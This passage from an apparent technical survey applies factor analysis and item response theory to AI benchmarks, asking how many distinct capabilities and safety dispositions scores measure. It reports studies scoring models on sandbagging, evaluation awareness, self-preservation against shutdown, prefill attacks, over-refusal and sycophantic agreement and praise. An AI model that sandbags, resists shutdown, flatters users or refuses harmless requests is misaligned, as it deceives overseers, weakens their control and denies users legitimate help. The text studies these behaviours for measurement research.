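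In *Honey, we shrunk the factor zoo*, a summary of their paper *Factor Zoo (.zip)* (2023), Swade, Hanauer and colleagues (2023) found that about 15 of more than 150 factors were enough to account for all the others. The 15 come from eight of the 13 themes, so five themes contributed none. About nine-tenths of the published factors were therefore unnecessary in the main analysis, but the usual models with three to five factors were too small. The number of factors needed rose to over 30 when the portfolios gave equal weight to every stock.

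### Leftover return and leftover variation

A benchmark's average score is not equivalent to an average return. If an evaluator regressed a new benchmark's scores on those of older benchmarks, the intercept would mostly reflect how hard the new questions are, so adding ten easy questions would change it. If the evaluator first rescaled every benchmark's scores to a mean of zero, as most analyses of score matrices do, the intercept would always be zero.

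For benchmarks, the informative part of the regression is e, the variation between models that the old scores do not explain. In Fama and French's data, the other four factors explained all of the value factor's average return but only about half of its variance. An economist who wants to explain average returns can therefore drop the value factor, but if it were a benchmark, the unexplained half of its variance could be a reason to keep it.

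Variation in a new benchmark's scores that older benchmarks don't explain can be random error, so a new benchmark needs evidence either that this variation is reliable or that it helps predict an outcome people care about.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models. Evaluators can estimate it by splitting the benchmark's prompts in half, scoring every model on each half and correlating the results. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full benchmark is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.67 gives a reliability of 0.80. Prompts from one template should stay in the same half, or the estimate will be too high.

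The standard correction for the effect of random error on a correlation is

correlation between constructs = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

If an old and a new benchmark each have a reliability of 0.80 and their scores correlate at 0.72, the estimated correlation between the constructs they measure is 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.80), or 0.90.

Without the correction, the new benchmark looks much more original than it is. A correlation of 0.72 means that the old score explains 52% of the variation in the new one. Of the remaining 48 percentage points, 20 are random error in the new score, and 13 are variation that the old score would have explained if it had no random error of its own. Only the other 15 are real differences between models that the old construct does not cover.

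An evaluator might try to show that the leftover variation is reliable by building two versions of the new benchmark, removing the old score from each, and correlating what remains. This check is easy to pass. If all three scores had a reliability of 0.80 and measured exactly the same construct, they would correlate with one another at 0.80, and the two sets of leftovers would still correlate at

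(0.80 − 0.80²) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.44.

The agreement arises because the old score measures its construct imperfectly, so controlling for the score does not fully control for the construct. Measuring the construct with several benchmarks, or with a longer one, reduces this problem.

The correction for unreliability is imprecise with few models and sensitive to errors in the reliability estimates. With 20 independent models, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.72 runs from 0.41 to 0.88. Dividing by 0.80 gives a range from 0.51 to 1.10, which includes both a moderate relationship and identical constructs. If both reliabilities were actually 0.90, the corrected correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

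The evaluator must also decide what counts as error. Running the same prompts twice captures the randomness in a model's answers but not the variation due to which prompts the designers happened to write, so it overstates reliability and makes the correction too small. If one judge model scores both benchmarks, its biases can push the two scores in the same direction. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further.

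### Predicting an outcome

Another way to test a new score is to check whether adding it to the old scores improves predictions of something outside the benchmarks, such as how often an agent causes incidents in real use. Psychologists call this improvement *incremental validity*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* ran a test of this general kind by adding propensity estimates to capability estimates.

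The gain depends heavily on how closely the new score resembles the old one. Suppose an old index and a new score each correlate at 0.50 with the outcome. The old index alone explains 0.50², or 25%, of the variation in the outcome. If the two scores correlate with each other at c, together they explain

2 × 0.50² / (1 + c).

This is 27.8% when c = 0.80 and 38.5% when c = 0.30. The new score therefore adds about 3 percentage points in the first case and about 13 in the second, although it looks equally good on its own in both.

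Smaller gains take more models to detect. An evaluator would need roughly 200 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gain at the 5% level, and about 40 for the 13-point gain.

A new score can produce a real gain without measuring a new construct. If the two scores measured the same construct, each with a reliability of 0.80, they would correlate at 0.80, as in the first case. The 3-point gain would then come entirely from averaging out random error, and the evaluator could get the same gain by doubling the length of the old benchmark.

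### A test on economic benchmarks

Public leaderboards now include benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether these measure something that a general index misses. Zhu used data from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates all the models itself under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how long it reasons.

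Zhu kept twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that must follow a company's policies. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction-following. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve.

Zhu removed the trend over time from the correlations by regressing each benchmark on release date and repeating the analysis on the residuals. This *date adjustment* resembles Kearns's adjustment for model size, but it works for commercial models whose size is secret. It also removes genuine progress, since newer models are usually better. The adjusted scores show how models differ from others released around the same time, which is what a buyer choosing between current models needs to know.

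Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The shares in the table come from a model with three latent factors, because the only factor in a one-factor model would account for 100% of the shared variance by definition.

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The largest latent factor accounts for over 50% of the variance the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Supported |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variation in that factor, and more than for the others | 50.5%, the highest of the three | Supported |
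| Date adjustment lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not supported |
| After date adjustment, the economic benchmarks form their own latent factor | One factor retained, so no separate economic factor | Not supported |
| Several latent factors predict economic scores better than one index | Squared error lower by 0.037 | Supported for linear methods |

The third hypothesis fell a tenth of a point short of its 15-point threshold, and the interval around the result runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data provide very little evidence for or against it. The reported result used one row per configuration, but the plan had called for one row per model. With one row per model, the drop was 24.1 points, which would have passed. Zhu had also chosen the threshold after misreading Kearns's results, but left it in place. Reporting a failure under these circumstances makes the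 rest of the study more credible, although the evidence that Zhu wrote the plan before collecting the data is fairly weak. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

The fourth verdict rests on parallel analysis, which retained a single latent factor before and after date adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. "Economic" is a doubtful name for that factor, because a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers (0.69) and a harder set of command-line tasks (0.82) had higher loadings on it than τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50). The plan listed the harder command-line tasks as economic, but Zhu later moved them to scientific coding.

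### Predicting a benchmark from the others

For the last hypothesis, Zhu had no outside outcome to predict, so Zhu used each economic benchmark in turn as the outcome. The procedure removes that benchmark and divides the 96 configurations into five groups. It uses four groups to estimate three latent factors from the other eleven benchmarks and to fit a rule for predicting the removed benchmark's score from those factors. It then predicts the scores of the fifth group. The procedure leaves out each group once, re-estimating the factors each time, so the method that predicts a configuration's score is never fitted to that configuration's data.

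The baseline prediction uses only the average of the eleven other scores. That average explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and the three factors explained 80.8%. With each benchmark's variance set to 1, using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Limiting the data to 89 distinct models gave a reduction of 0.038. Predictions improved for three of the four benchmarks individually, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

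These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. Another linear method, elastic net, gave 0.036. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors instead increased the squared error, by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. The plan had not specified a method, so the "supported" verdict depends on a choice Zhu made later.

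Ridge regression is a defensible choice because it had the lowest error of the four methods, whether it used the index or the three factors. Decision trees usually need more than 96 examples to learn a smooth relationship from several inputs, so their failure to use the extra information does not show that it was absent. The number of factors was another free choice, but using two, four or five factors also gave lower error than the index. The interval treats models from the same developer as independent, so it leaves out one source of uncertainty.

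### How both verdicts can hold

Zhu's structural test found one latent factor, but several factors predicted better than one index. The two tests have very different thresholds. With 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks, the structural test, parallel analysis, required a second eigenvalue above 1.57, and the observed one was 0.91. The predictive test needs only a small, consistent reduction in error.

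The same disagreement appears in a simple example with twelve benchmarks in two groups of six, where correlations are 0.82 within a group and 0.72 between groups. The first component accounts for 78.5% of the variance, close to the 79.4% in Zhu's data. The second eigenvalue is only 0.78 because the groups are so similar, so parallel analysis would discard the component that separates them. Yet the groups help predict a held-out benchmark. The average of the other eleven explains 74.5% of its variation, and using a separate average for each group raises this to 78.9%.

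The predictive result is therefore evidence that the twelve benchmarks contain more than one dimension, but it doesn't show that the economic benchmarks are the source. The gain for the eight other benchmarks was larger, at 0.048 on average. The predictors of each economic benchmark also included the other three, so the test can't show that the academic benchmarks lack something the economic ones have. Zhu acknowledges that showing this would require removing all four economic benchmarks from the predictors at once, or using an outside measure of performance at work.

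This test is also difficult to use in defense of a benchmark, because the better the other benchmarks predict a score, the less that score adds to them. The three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores, which leaves at most 12% for new information and random error combined. The predictions also used scores that were not adjusted for date, so part of the gain may come from benchmarks that improved at different times. A buyer comparing models released in the same month may see a smaller gain.

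Zhu recommends that designers of new benchmarks run both tests, and interprets failure on both as a sign that a benchmark only remeasures general progress. A benchmark of pure noise would also fail both, because it would share nothing with the others, and so would a perfectly reliable benchmark of a property that no other benchmark measures. Zhu notes that such a benchmark needs an outside criterion, but a second benchmark of the same property, written by a different team, could also distinguish it from noise.

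## Whether differently named safety dispositions are distinct

Researchers can count the distinct properties behind safety scores the same way they count abilities. Two studies from 2026 did this for dispositions such as honesty, resistance to manipulation and corrigibility (accepting human correction and control). One found a single dominant component, while the other found that a single latent factor fitted badly and adopted a three-factor model.

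### One component behind 37 behaviours

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility and scheming. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user points out that WeWork and Uber lost money too, and later cites experience at a well-known startup programme. The model passes if it maintains its objection. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 (worst) to 5.

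The models' average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of the 666 possible pairs of the 37 behaviours, 95.3% correlated positively across models, with a mean correlation of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%, and parallel analysis retained only the first. Petrova and Burden concluded that alignment "behaves as a unified construct". They suggested that a few well-chosen behaviours could stand in for the full set, and that training on one property may improve others.

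Some of the 37 names look like duplicates. The list includes "privacy" and "privacy protection", "autonomy" and "appropriate autonomy", and three kinds of deception. Such overlaps increase the first component's share, as the overlapping parts of MMLU did for capability. But some behaviours with different definitions were just as hard to separate. Resistance to "boundary erosion", where a user moves step by step from innocent requests to harmful ones, correlated with "deception" at 0.94. This suggests that the two scores rank the 24 models almost identically.

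### Behaviours that fit the component poorly

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.11. This is too weak to show a relationship in either direction, since with 24 independent models the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. Petrova and Burden took the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But under their rubric, a model scores 5 if it supports keeping a switch that can shut it down, so a negative loading means the opposite, that models with high general scores were slightly less supportive of the switch.

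The squared loadings show that the component explains less than a quarter of the variance in self-preservation and in six other behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), evaluation awareness, instruction hierarchy, corrigibility, prefill attacks and bias in the model's own favour. An evaluator who tested only a few behaviours with high loadings would learn little about these seven, several of which matter for keeping control of an AI system.

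Ceiling effects may explain some of the low loadings. Nearly every model did well on sandbagging and evaluation awareness, which both averaged 4.83, so the component had little variation to explain. Scores on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, varied more, averaging 3.17 and ranging from 1.80 to 4.76, yet the component explained only 24% of their variance. That makes resistance to prefill attacks a better candidate for a separate property than self-preservation, although the prefill loading of 0.49 has a wide interval, from 0.11 to 0.75.

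### What 24 models can establish

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the usual checks of whether a sample suits factor analysis are impossible with more behaviours than models, and they call for replication with more models. They also note that several indicators agree: the positive correlations, the result of the parallel analysis, the size of the first component and an internal consistency of 0.978, where 1 is perfect.

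The indicators agree largely because they all depend on the average correlation. Internal consistency, measured here by Cronbach's alpha, is approximately

(37 × 0.54) / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.98

for 37 behaviours with a mean correlation of 0.54. If the mean correlation were only 0.20, alpha would still be 0.90, because it rises with the number of behaviours. Likewise, if every pair correlated at exactly 0.54, the first component would explain 55% of the variance. The indicators are close to being one piece of evidence reported four times.

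The parallel analysis had little chance of finding a second dimension. In random data with 24 models and 37 behaviours, the second component often has an eigenvalue above 4, so a real one would need about 4.5 to stand out. A component confined to four behaviours can't have an eigenvalue above 4, even if those behaviours correlate perfectly. The robustness category has only three behaviours, so the analysis could not have identified it as a separate dimension however distinct it was. The data show that there is a large common component but don't rule out others.

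### Three other explanations for the common component

A single judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored all 37 behaviours. If it gives higher scores to, say, long and careful answers regardless of the behaviour under test, models that write such answers will score higher on everything. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 of the conversations, and the two models' scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72 respectively. All three judges rated Claude models above the others by a similar margin, which is good evidence against a bias towards Claude but does not rule out other biases that the judges share. Human raters agreed well with the judge's scores on 50 scenarios (0.84), but they rarely identified the same failures in the conversations. A more direct check would correlate one judge's scores for honesty with *another* judge's scores for manipulation, and so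 on for all pairs of behaviours.

A company that invests heavily in safety training probably works on many behaviours at once, which could make the behaviours correlate without any common disposition inside the models. Suppose differences between developers accounted for 54% of the variation in each behaviour, and a developer that did well on one did equally well on the rest. Every pair of behaviours would then correlate at 0.54, as in the actual data, even if the behaviours were unrelated among models from the same developer. Petrova and Burden accept that similar training across objectives could explain their result. The closed models in their study averaged 4.05 and the open ones 3.41, a gap they attribute mainly to investment in alignment training and testing.

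Across 19 of the models, general alignment scores correlated at 0.72 with a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variation in alignment. With only 19 models, however, the 95% interval around the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the shared variance could be from 16% to 78%. For comparison, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 0.81 among chat models.

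Capability probably explains only part of the correlation between these behaviours. Two behaviours with loadings of 0.8 on the common component correlate at about 0.64. If capability affects them only through that component, adjusting for capability lowers their correlation to 0.46, or to 0.28 if the true link with capability is at the top of its interval. Some of the remaining correlation could reflect ability that the capability index doesn't measure.

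### Evidence from a single developer

OpenAI data help to separate these explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared scores on a large set of alignment evaluations across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. Different teams had built many of the evaluations, using different grading methods. The mean correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, though this is higher than chance would produce. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, which also exceeds the 15.3% to 20.8% found in shuffled data.

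One would expect the contrast with 0.54 if a shared judge and differences between developers had produced much of Petrova and Burden's component. The contrast doesn't prove this, because models from one company differ less from each other than models from nine companies do, which weakens correlations, and some of the evaluations may be noisy.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. They compared this model with one trained for just as long on the standard data. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 14 of the gains and one loss were significant.

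These behaviours are therefore connected within a model. But the training rewarded good behaviour in general, so the result is clearer evidence of transfer from health to other settings than of transfer between named dispositions. A sharper test would reward only one disposition, such as honesty, and measure whether another, such as corrigibility, improved.

### The two-parameter item response model

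*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) starts from models' answers to individual prompts. The researchers collected answers from 192 models on eight existing safety benchmarks. To study how the benchmarks relate, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different questions. The *two-parameter model* gives the probability that model m produces the answer that the benchmark rewards on item j as

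P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's "ability", b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When θ equals b, the probability of success is 50%. The discrimination determines how quickly that probability changes around this point. For an item with a = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 12%. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for distinguishing the two models.

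Calling θ "ability" is misleading here. A benchmark of harmful requests usually rewards refusal, so θ measures how readily a model refuses, whether or not refusing takes skill.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted the statistical model separately to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight estimates of θ. They then applied factor analysis to the resulting table of 134 rows and eight columns.

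Fitting thousands of items to fewer than 200 models is unstable, because if an item happens to divide the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination has no upper limit. When the researchers fitted two halves of the model pool separately, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Using priors that pull back extreme values raised that figure to 76%.

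The item response model probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to six safety benchmarks and found that its ability estimates ranked AI models almost exactly as plain scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The main difference was near the ceiling, where the estimates separated AI models with nearly equal plain scores. Spagliardi and colleagues assumed one trait per benchmark and named this as a limitation, since an AI model may resist direct harmful requests but not hidden instructions.

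### Three latent factors behind eight benchmarks

In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one latent factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an error index of 0.32 (values below 0.06 count as a close fit). Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three-factor solution was the first to pass another common measure of fit, though its error index still did not fall below 0.06.

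| Latent factor | Benchmark | What it is meant to test | How the answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge |
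| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Similarity to reference answers |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health questions | Matching set phrases |

The evidence for a second factor is stronger than for a third. One form of parallel analysis retained three factors and another retained two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted a model to the individual items that allowed each item to depend on several abilities. Moving from one dimension to two greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit. Adding a third gave less than half as much improvement, and two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers therefore regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion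 and use three factors as a description.

Two of their factors rest on only two benchmarks each, so one odd benchmark could change the results. Parallel analysis may again be too lenient because many of the models are related. The full set of 192 includes 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

The estimates for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward a model for refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 across models. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the two kinds of benchmark measure opposite ends of one factor. A developer can raise a model's HarmBench score and lower its OR-Bench-Hard score by making it more cautious about everything.

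An average of such benchmarks depends on how many of each kind it contains. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, and a more permissive model refuses 80% and answers 90%. With one benchmark of each kind, the permissive model averages 85% and the strict model 77.5%. With three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, the strict model averages 86.3% and the permissive model 82.5%.

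Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging makes the average far more coherent, raising the mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. But this average measures strictness, and a higher value is not necessarily better, because a model that refused every request would get the maximum. Reporting the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately avoids this problem.

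*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated fresh prompts for 24 models and also found that safety and over-refusal were strongly coupled. In the OpenAI experiment, a model trained on beneficial behaviour in many settings refused 23.9% of the time on alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5%. Where neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, so its gains did not depend on refusing.

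The trade-off is not absolute, since a correlation of −0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. Some models therefore do better on both than their strictness would predict. *OR-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the over-refusal benchmark, calls refusal "a false binary" because a model can respond usefully to a request without supplying the harmful part. Training models to do this could weaken the correlation in future model pools.

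### Where the names mislead

Four of the eight benchmarks in the table other than OR-Bench-Hard have names or stated aims that suggest they test refusal of harmful requests, and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark has the same aim. These five are spread over all three latent factors.

The most surprising result is that Do-Not-Answer, which is named and designed as a test of declining to answer, grouped with TruthfulQA. The truthfulness factor had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). The two benchmarks may really overlap, because some Do-Not-Answer questions invite misinformation and a good reply corrects the false premise. AdvBench, one of the best-known tests of refusal, grouped with a set of health questions.

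The three latent factors exactly match the scoring methods in the table's last column, which suggests another explanation. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the first group, simpler trained programs scored both in the second, and phrase matching scored both in the third. Phrase matching can miss unusually worded refusals, which would lower a model's scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC. The "contextual harm" factor could therefore partly reflect how models phrase refusals.

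Differences in scoring method can't easily explain the refusal trade-off, because language-model judges scored the benchmarks at both ends of it. They are a serious alternative explanation for the split between the refusal and contextual-harm factors, which correlate at 0.65. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise loadings and are "not necessarily validated constructs". Even "refusal strictness" may be too simple, since *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found more than one dimension within HarmBench alone.

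An average can hide such differences. Deniz and colleagues examined a suite of nine safety tests. Seven measure refusal of harmful prompts, and two measure whether the model's output contains harmful language. The average of all nine was uncorrelated with models' ranking on fresh harmful prompts (rank correlation −0.02), but the average of the seven refusal tests had a rank correlation of 0.67. The other two tests clearly measure something other than refusal. This does not make them bad tests, since the fresh prompts also tested refusal.

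### Why the counts differ

| | Petrova and Burden | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the structural analysis | 24 | 134 |
| Scores per model | 37 behaviours | 8 benchmarks |
| Test format | Mostly conversations under pressure | Single prompts |
| Scoring | One judge for everything | Each benchmark's own method |
| Separate test of over-refusal | No | Yes |
| Variance explained by one dimension | 60.2% | 47% |
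| Dimensions retained | 1 | 3 |

The shares of 60.2% and 47% are fairly close, given that one comes from principal components and the other from factor analysis. The bigger difference between the studies is that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with 134 models and eight scores, could test how well a single factor fitted, and rejected it, while Petrova and Burden had too few models to run that test.

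The scoring could push the two counts of dimensions in opposite directions. A single judge adds the same bias to every score, which makes behaviours look more alike, while a different scorer for each group of benchmarks makes them look more distinct. The true number of dimensions could therefore lie between the two results.

Petrova and Burden's judge rewarded helpfulness, but none of their 37 behaviours is answering harmless requests that look harmful. If the models that score highest on their "general alignment" component also refuse more of these requests, the component partly measures caution. Adding an over-refusal test wouldn't necessarily add a dimension, though, because measures with a strong negative correlation can share a factor just as positively correlated ones can.

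The results conflict most on honesty. In Petrova and Burden's data, honesty and rejecting malicious system prompts each have a loading of 0.87, which implies a correlation of about 0.76 between them. In the other study, truthfulness and refusal strictness are unrelated. The two studies may be measuring different things, since TruthfulQA rewards factual knowledge and the pressure scenarios test whether a model abandons what it has said.

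### Data that would settle it

A first check would need little new testing. Judging by their names, 18 of Petrova and Burden's 24 models were also tested on all eight of the other study's benchmarks, and Petrova and Burden have published their scores for each scenario. If refusal strictness on the eight benchmarks correlated at 0.76 with honesty in the scenarios, the 95% interval with 18 independent models would run from 0.45 to 0.91. Eighteen models are therefore enough to distinguish a correlation that strong from one near zero, but too few to determine the number of latent factors.

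Counting the distinct dispositions would require running the same large pool of models on both sets of tests, with at least two judges scoring every answer. If the groups in the table still appeared when one judge scored all eight benchmarks, differences in scoring method could not have created them. A single judge's preferences could not explain Petrova and Burden's correlations if they held when different judges scored the two behaviours in each pair. Analysts would also need a capability index and several models from each developer, so that they could compare models within a company.

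*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides scoring rubrics and test items for 28 propensities. Researchers could use these to study whether differently named safety dispositions are distinct. A team of AI researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists defined the propensities together and grouped them into clusters. The team warns that the clusters do not show how propensities interact or whether some are special cases of others. Scores from many models on all 28 propensities would provide evidence on both questions.

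## Whether one name covers one disposition

Most leaderboards report one HarmBench score per model, as did the study of eight safety benchmarks. A single score is reasonable if all the items measure one disposition, but if they measure several, two models with the same score can behave quite differently. The jingle fallacy can therefore occur within one benchmark as well as between two benchmarks that share a name.

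### Three kinds of refusal in HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five safety benchmarks. Four of the five contain requests that a model should refuse. On three of those, the models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, leaving too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

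The analysis covers 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. There are 199 direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 requests placed in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted item response models with different numbers of dimensions to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. They measured prediction error by *log-loss*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the observed result. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of passing would give about 0.63.

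| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension (best version) | 0.322 |
| Three dimensions: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, one for each topic | 0.255 |

The three-dimensional model typically gave the correct outcome a probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the one-dimensional model. It did better in all five random splits of the data.

Copyright seems to account for most of this. The standard and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. When they removed the copyright items, separating standard from contextual requests lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability given to the observed result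 by about one percentage point. The improvement appeared in every split, but it is small enough that many users could treat the remaining 298 items as one scale.

The held-out results also came from the same models and items as the rest of the data, so some of the extra dimensions may describe groups of related models in this pool. Those dimensions might not apply to new models.

### Comparing equally strict models on single items

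If HarmBench measured only refusal, two equally strict models should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company built them. An item that breaks this rule shows *differential item functioning*. Exam designers use the concept to find questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability.

A difference in pass rates between two developers' models does not by itself show that an item works differently for them. Suppose strict models pass an item 90% of the time and lenient ones 30%, regardless of developer. If eight of developer A's ten models are strict and only two of developer B's ten are, A's models will pass 78% of the time and B's 42%, only because A has more strict models. In the HELM data, closed models averaged 0.78 and open models 0.51, yet no item functioned differently between the two groups once the analysis had matched models on strictness.

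Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated strictness, compared the two developers within each band, and used the Mantel–Haenszel test to combine the comparisons into one statistic per item. To correct for testing many items, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without any developer differences and set the threshold from the largest statistic in each set.

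Thirteen items exceeded the threshold when the researchers matched models on the single HarmBench score, but only one did when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items.

When a score mixes several behaviours, models with similar totals can differ on particular items for that reason alone. A model that passes 50% of the copyright items and 80% of the others has almost the same total score as one that passes 90% and 67%. Anyone who matches the two on total score may wrongly attribute their difference on copyright items to quirks of the individual items.

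Matching on the copyright score removes any general difference in how the two developers' models handle copyright, so the test can detect only items that depart from that difference. The drop from 13 items to one therefore does not show that the models treat copyright the same way.

The groups are also very small, with 21 and 11 models. Suppose equally strict OpenAI and Anthropic models pass an item 80% and 40% of the time. If the models are independent, the chance of detecting this 40-point gap after a Bonferroni correction for 398 items is well under 10%. But the simulations treated models from one company as independent, which makes false alarms more likely. Stewart and colleagues present the results as describing these particular models, not the two developers in general.

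Sometimes there is no obvious way to match the groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the same benchmarks in different languages and notes that equal ability is hard to define across languages because the language affects how well models perform overall.

Capability benchmarks offer far larger pools of models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used results from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. They first adjusted for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, then looked for items that still favoured one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama. They then rescored the models on the half of the items that depended least on family, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same.

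The overall rankings barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. Random halves of the same benchmarks reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. No family gained consistently, so the benchmarks do not seem to be biased towards any one of them. The remaining differences between families may reflect real skills that the adjustment missed. In either case, a lead of less than one point is weak evidence because it often depends on which items the designers happened to include.

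### Sycophantic agreement and praise

"Sycophancy" covers an even wider range of behaviour than refusal. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five main ways of measuring it in the literature and noted that existing research did not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Some researchers use the word for giving up a correct answer under pressure, and others use it for adopting the user's opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also describes "social sycophancy", excessive care to protect the user's self-image.

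Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether two of these behaviours can change separately inside a model. They defined *sycophantic agreement* as repeating a user's false claim even though the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. For example, the model agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. *Sycophantic praise* is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user's claim is true. They also studied *genuine agreement*, where the model agrees with a correct claim.

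Their method uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over examples that show it and subtracted the average over examples that do not, which gives a direction in the space of activations. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model was answering, a technique called *steering*, and counted how often each behaviour occurred.

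The table gives the average change in percentage points across the layers of each model.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
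| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The behaviours were less separate in Llama, where steering the praise behaviour changed another behaviour by almost eight points. But in all three models, the steered behaviour changed several times as much as any other.

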